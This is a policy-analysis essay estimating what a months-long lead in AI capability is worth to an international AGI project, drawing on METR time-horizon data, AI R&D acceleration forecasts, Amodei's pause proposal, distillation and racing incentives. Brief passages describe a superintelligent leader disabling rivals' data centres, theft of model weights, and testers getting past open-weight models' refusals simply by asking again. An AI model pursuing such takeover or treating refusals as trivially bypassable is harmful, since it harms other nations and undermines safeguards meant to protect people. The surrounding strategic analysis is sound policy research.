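METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sums up a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

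If a follower trails by L months, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/3.6)

A lag of seven months is 1.94 doublings, so the leader can handle tasks about 3.9 times as long as the follower can. When the leader can handle 27-hour tasks, the follower can handle tasks of about seven hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. The table compares that slower pace with today's and with a hypothetical future pace twice as fast as today's.

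| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 6.9 times | 47 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the factor. If progress speeds up, a follower that stays seven months behind therefore falls further behind in ability.

The calculation assumes that the follower is now where the leader was L months ago on the same kind of task. But lags differ between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ranged from about two months to more than eight, which gives a factor of 1.5 to 5. The time horizons are also uncertain. In March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, partly because the old ones no longer distinguished between the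 best models.

The time-horizon trend also doesn't cover all the work that matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Choices of research direction are similarly hard to check, so a fourfold lead in time horizon may mean a smaller lead in research ability.

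Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart misleads people about real work. Extrapolating from METR's data gives the leading models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam compares this with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. It is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

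These figures seem inconsistent with another from the same OpenAI post, *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. But 80% is a much stricter standard than 50%, and the agents' performance is very uneven. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running models efficiently.

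For a joint project, how fast task horizons grow matters more than how long they are, because the ratio between leader and follower would be the same if both had horizons 100 times shorter. Naam's second finding therefore matters more. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If real-world horizons doubled only once a year, a seven-month lead would be worth a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.9. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but they are a good reason to treat 3.9 as nearer the top of the range than the middle.

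### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead would be worth far more if the project's models could greatly accelerate its own research. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, splits this feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. For the loop to speed up by itself, without additional chips, the three stages together must be strong enough.

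Suppose AI has taken over AI research, and the first doubling of its ability takes six months. Better AI then increases the research effort, but the next doubling is also harder, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. If effort grows faster than difficulty, each doubling might take 80% as long as the one before. The doublings take 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would fit into

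6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

Some physical limit would stop the process before then. If difficulty grows faster than effort, each doubling might instead take 20% longer than the last. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than a follower that takes the same path six months later.

| Months since AI took over research | Each doubling takes 20% longer | Equally long | 20% less time |
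|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 24 | 1.6 times | 2 times | 8.6 times |
| 27 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 30 times |

The lag is six months in every cell. A modest difference in how quickly research gets harder can make that lag either trivial or overwhelming, and nobody can yet measure that rate well.

The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company is making progress about twice as fast as before. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so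 outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

Davidson concludes that the first stage of the loop is much stronger than it seemed. The second stage is also stronger, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without a matching increase in computing power. This rules out the view that progress can't go faster than the supply of chips allows. But experiments need chips, so a shortage could still hold research back later. Some new methods may also work only in much larger training runs. Davidson thinks an accelerating loop "could go either way". Even without acceleration, automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster.

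The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario and later *AI 2040*, expects more. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and converts it into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (80% of one doubling, or 2^0.8). It then forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones.

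| What the method projects forward | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing promising research | July to September 2027 |
| How much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

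Lifland and colleagues also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Most of the five results extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress, and several rely on data from Anthropic, so they are weaker confirmation than five independent results would be. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Its developers say they don't know why it was wrong.

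The August version described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the computing power, adjusted for better methods, at which AI could replace human programmers. The original version relied on METR's time horizons for this, but nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough. The August version therefore also uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

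Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. A later update raised this to 75%. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. A six-month lead would cover half of this period at the scenario's pace and perhaps a third at the slower pace.

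### When six months would be decisive

Forethought suggests that an intelligence explosion might make AI methods 100,000 times as efficient within a year and double the economy every year. If the efficiency gain were steady, a project six months ahead would have methods about 316 times as efficient as its follower's. With ten times as many chips, it could do the equivalent of 3,000 times as much computing. Yet its economy would be only 41% larger than if it were six months behind.

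A lead of several months would matter most for activities that consist almost entirely of computing, such as AI research and cyber attacks. The project could probably break into the follower's systems, or defend its own, before the follower knew what had changed. An advantage that depends on factories, power stations or aircraft would take longer to build, and the follower might have the same AI before the leader finished.

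In Davidson's slower case, six months would be valuable but not decisive. At the frontier's recent pace, six months is worth about 7 ECI points, so at two to three times that speed it would be worth 14 to 21. The leader would have a clearly better model at any given time, but the follower would get the same model half a year later.

### Could a follower without the project's compute keep pace?

These examples assume that the follower makes the same progress as the leader, six months later. A follower with a tenth of the chips probably couldn't keep up that pace. Its research would be slower whether the limit is experiments or labour, because running experiments and running AI researchers both take chips. Epoch AI expects the leaders' ability to run more of the best models on their own research to become important in the next few years. That advantage could then widen the gap in capability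 even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Epoch AI also thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to close much of the compute gap in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because China's own chip production is hard to expand. It is much less sure about later years, because developers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and Chinese manufacturers may catch up.

A follower with a good enough base model could also keep up by training it on the answers of the leader's released models. It would then lag by roughly the release delay plus the time copying takes. The answers would pass on the models' skills but not the more efficient training methods behind them, so if better methods drove an intelligence explosion, the follower would find it harder and harder to build a good enough base model.

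Outsiders could also use API access to speed up their own research, without distilling the project's model. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. Suppose a follower has only its own AI, which is six months old, and is otherwise identical to the leader. Each month, the follower would make 1.2 months of progress, measured at the pace before AI sped it up, and the leader would make 1.7, so the gap would grow by half a month. If the follower could buy access to the leader's current model for its research, the gap would stop growing.

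A treaty that aims to keep AI's ability to improve AI under the project's control would have to explicitly restrict the use of its models for AI research. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, and the objections to its hidden safeguard show how hard it is to separate frontier research from ordinary technical work. Limiting how much each customer can use would be simpler, because a person asking for help with a program needs far fewer tokens than a thousand AI researchers working day and night.

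### Time to pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a waiting period that can be compared with the lead. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

A wait of 60 to 90 days fits easily into a six-month lead, but a company would have to repeat it for each new model. Two analyses estimate the total delay using the AI Futures Project's models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the waiting rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to the arrival of superintelligence.

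| Wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | No estimate |

Lifland gives a single median of about two months for the whole range of 60 to 90 days, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work. The delays are fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the company continues its research with the last model it was allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

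A project that waited 60 days each time, while its follower didn't wait at all, would lose about four months of its lead on the way to superintelligence. It would arrive two months before the follower if it started six months ahead, and at almost the same time if it started four months ahead. With today's typical lead, the project could therefore follow Amodei's rule and just avoid falling behind, but it couldn't be very confident of that with the 90-day version.

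This comparison is too pessimistic if the follower depends on copying. Epoch AI points out that training on a rival's outputs and reproducing its inventions mainly help a developer catch up, and that a developer needs its own inventions to overtake. A follower that only copies would soon have nothing new to copy once the project paused, so it may catch up but can't get far ahead. The lead that matters for a pause is therefore the time an independent rival would need to overtake the project using its own researchers, chips and large training runs. The draft treaty's limits on training runs and chips would slow such a rival. However, a follower that has caught up needs only one good idea of its own to get ahead.

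If the project gave outsiders access to a new model during the pause, while its own researchers were still waiting, outsiders could use it for AI research first. The release delay should therefore be at least as long as the pause, unless the project can reliably block such research.

It is uncertain whether a few months would make AI much safer. Amodei (2026) argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

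These positions are compatible because six months is enough to test a new model thoroughly, fix a fault the tests reveal, or stop briefly after a serious incident, but not enough for a research programme that might take a decade. A project could pause several times if it regained its lead in between. For example, if it progressed at twice the follower's speed, it could make up for a three-month pause with three months of work. But it would then spend half its time moving very fast, which may be what the pauses were meant to avoid.

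### Time for defenders to prepare

A lead delays the spread of a dangerous ability but doesn't prevent it if followers later reach the same level. UK AISI describes open-weight models' lag in cyber skills as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar skills without the safeguards. It warns that the four-to-seven-month lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps of April 2026.

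Four months is useful to a software company that can use the project's model to find and repair flaws in its own products, but less useful to a hospital that runs old equipment and updates it once a year. Defenders would also keep some advantage after those four months. By the time a follower six months behind matched today's model, defenders working with the project could have one with a time horizon about three times as long.

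A lead of several months helps defenders prepare only if they can use the model during that time. A project that kept a model entirely to itself for six months, then opened it to everyone, would use up its lead without preparing anyone. The value of a lead also depends on the kind of danger. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, while a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing. If the project's models became dangerous in biology, the same six months would provide much less protection.

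A permanent ban on a use is even harder to maintain, because it fails as soon as one follower offers the same capability without the restriction. To make the ban last, governments would have to regulate what followers release, and the project's lead would only give them time to agree on how to do that.

### A lasting monopoly

If a monopoly means that nobody else has AGI, a project whose nearest follower stays six months behind has a monopoly for only six months. That might satisfy Forethought's minimum, which is "at least a short-term monopoly". But Forethought's draft treaty sets up an interim arrangement and gives members up to five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner, to agree on a permanent one. A follower six months behind could have AGI for four and a half of those years, and the members would then be negotiating about a technology they no longer controlled alone.

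The project could still always have the best model. This weaker kind of monopoly would be worth money, since some customers pay a lot for the best. But the follower's model limits what the project can charge for everything else, especially if the follower's model costs far less to run, as recent open-weight models do. Countries in good standing that expected a large income from their equity might be disappointed.

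Only an accelerating feedback loop could turn a lead of months into a lasting monopoly. If the project reached superintelligence before its rivals had automated their research, it might be able to prevent them from ever catching up, either by disabling their data centres or by offering terms they would have to accept. Anyone who wants a monopoly for safety reasons should be uncomfortable with this outcome, because it depends on the project rushing through the most dangerous stage, which the monopoly was meant to let it go through slowly.

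### Reasons to race

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a country's decision to race can depend on the length of the lead. Suppose the country values winning at 100 and good standing at 8, and puts the burden of racing at 10. It will race if its chance of winning is above 18%, since 18% of 100, minus 10, equals 8. It would stay out if it were two years behind with a 5% chance of winning, but would race if it were six months behind with a 20% chance. In the second case, the project could persuade it to stay out by raising the value of good standing from 8 to 15, which would raise the threshold to 25%.

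If the country believes that the winner of an intelligence explosion will dominate the world, so that winning is worth 300, the threshold falls from 18% to 6%. Hardly any benefit the project could reasonably offer would then keep a close follower out. The same belief gives the country a reason to steal or sabotage, because a six-month lag that is tolerable now might soon become permanent. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the weights. Stealing the weights would eliminate almost all of a lead of any length.

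A country close behind the leader can also gain from racing even if it doesn't expect to win. Forethought lists threats that America's allies could make to get a share of control over AGI, including building a rival "Airbus for AGI", cutting corners to go faster, and selling model weights to China. These threats are more credible from a country six months behind than from one three years behind. So a government may support its AI companies mainly to get better terms from the project.

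A lead alone therefore reliably discourages a race only if it is very long. Today's typical lead leaves a capable rival with a reasonable chance of winning and a strong fear of losing. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown for both countries. This wouldn't require the United States to stay far ahead, but each side would have to check that the other had stopped.

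### Why a short lead might be desirable

A longer lead is an advantage for the project but a danger to people outside it, because the project could use its models against them. At today's pace, a six-month lead gives the project's models a time horizon about three times as long as that of its nearest follower's models, and a two-year lead would make it about 100 times as long. With a threefold gap, a country can probably still protect its networks, check the project's claims and refuse a bad bargain, but with a 100-fold gap it would depend on the project's goodwill.

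Concentration of power is one of Forethought's main hesitations about an international project, compared with well-regulated private companies. It considers preventing any single country from becoming a dictatorship one of the two main benefits of a good design. Its voting rules and split encryption keys would restrain the United States only through the other members. Countries in good standing get no votes through their reserved equity that could stop the members acting together, so models that the project can't switch off are a form of insurance for them.

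Diffusion is a limited check on power. Someone with a copied model and few chips can run only a few copies of it, so the project could still do far more with the same technology. Countries that already have large data centres are best able to use copies, and some of them are dictatorships. Copying would spread power to perhaps five or ten governments and companies much more than to the other 180 countries.

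The main reply to the case for diffusion is that copies may lack the original's safeguards. Many safeguards are separate systems that monitor how customers use a model, block some requests and close accounts. A student model doesn't acquire these by training on the teacher's answers. It may learn to refuse dangerous requests, but UK AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often remove this training easily. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's cyber tests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

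Those tests covered open-weight models in general, not copies specifically. The reply is weaker against a follower that keeps its weights private and monitors its customers, or if the project filtered dangerous skills out of the answers the copy learned from. But once a single follower publishes its weights, no one can control the model, and most of the strongest followers today publish theirs.

API access to the project's models after a short delay would give outsiders nearly the same abilities as the project while keeping the safeguards in place. This access would help them defend their networks and check the project's claims for as long as the project allowed it, but it would not protect them from the project itself, which could cut them off in a crisis. Only a copy of the model on their own machines would give them that protection, and the project could not withdraw the copy if its owner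 used it for an attack.
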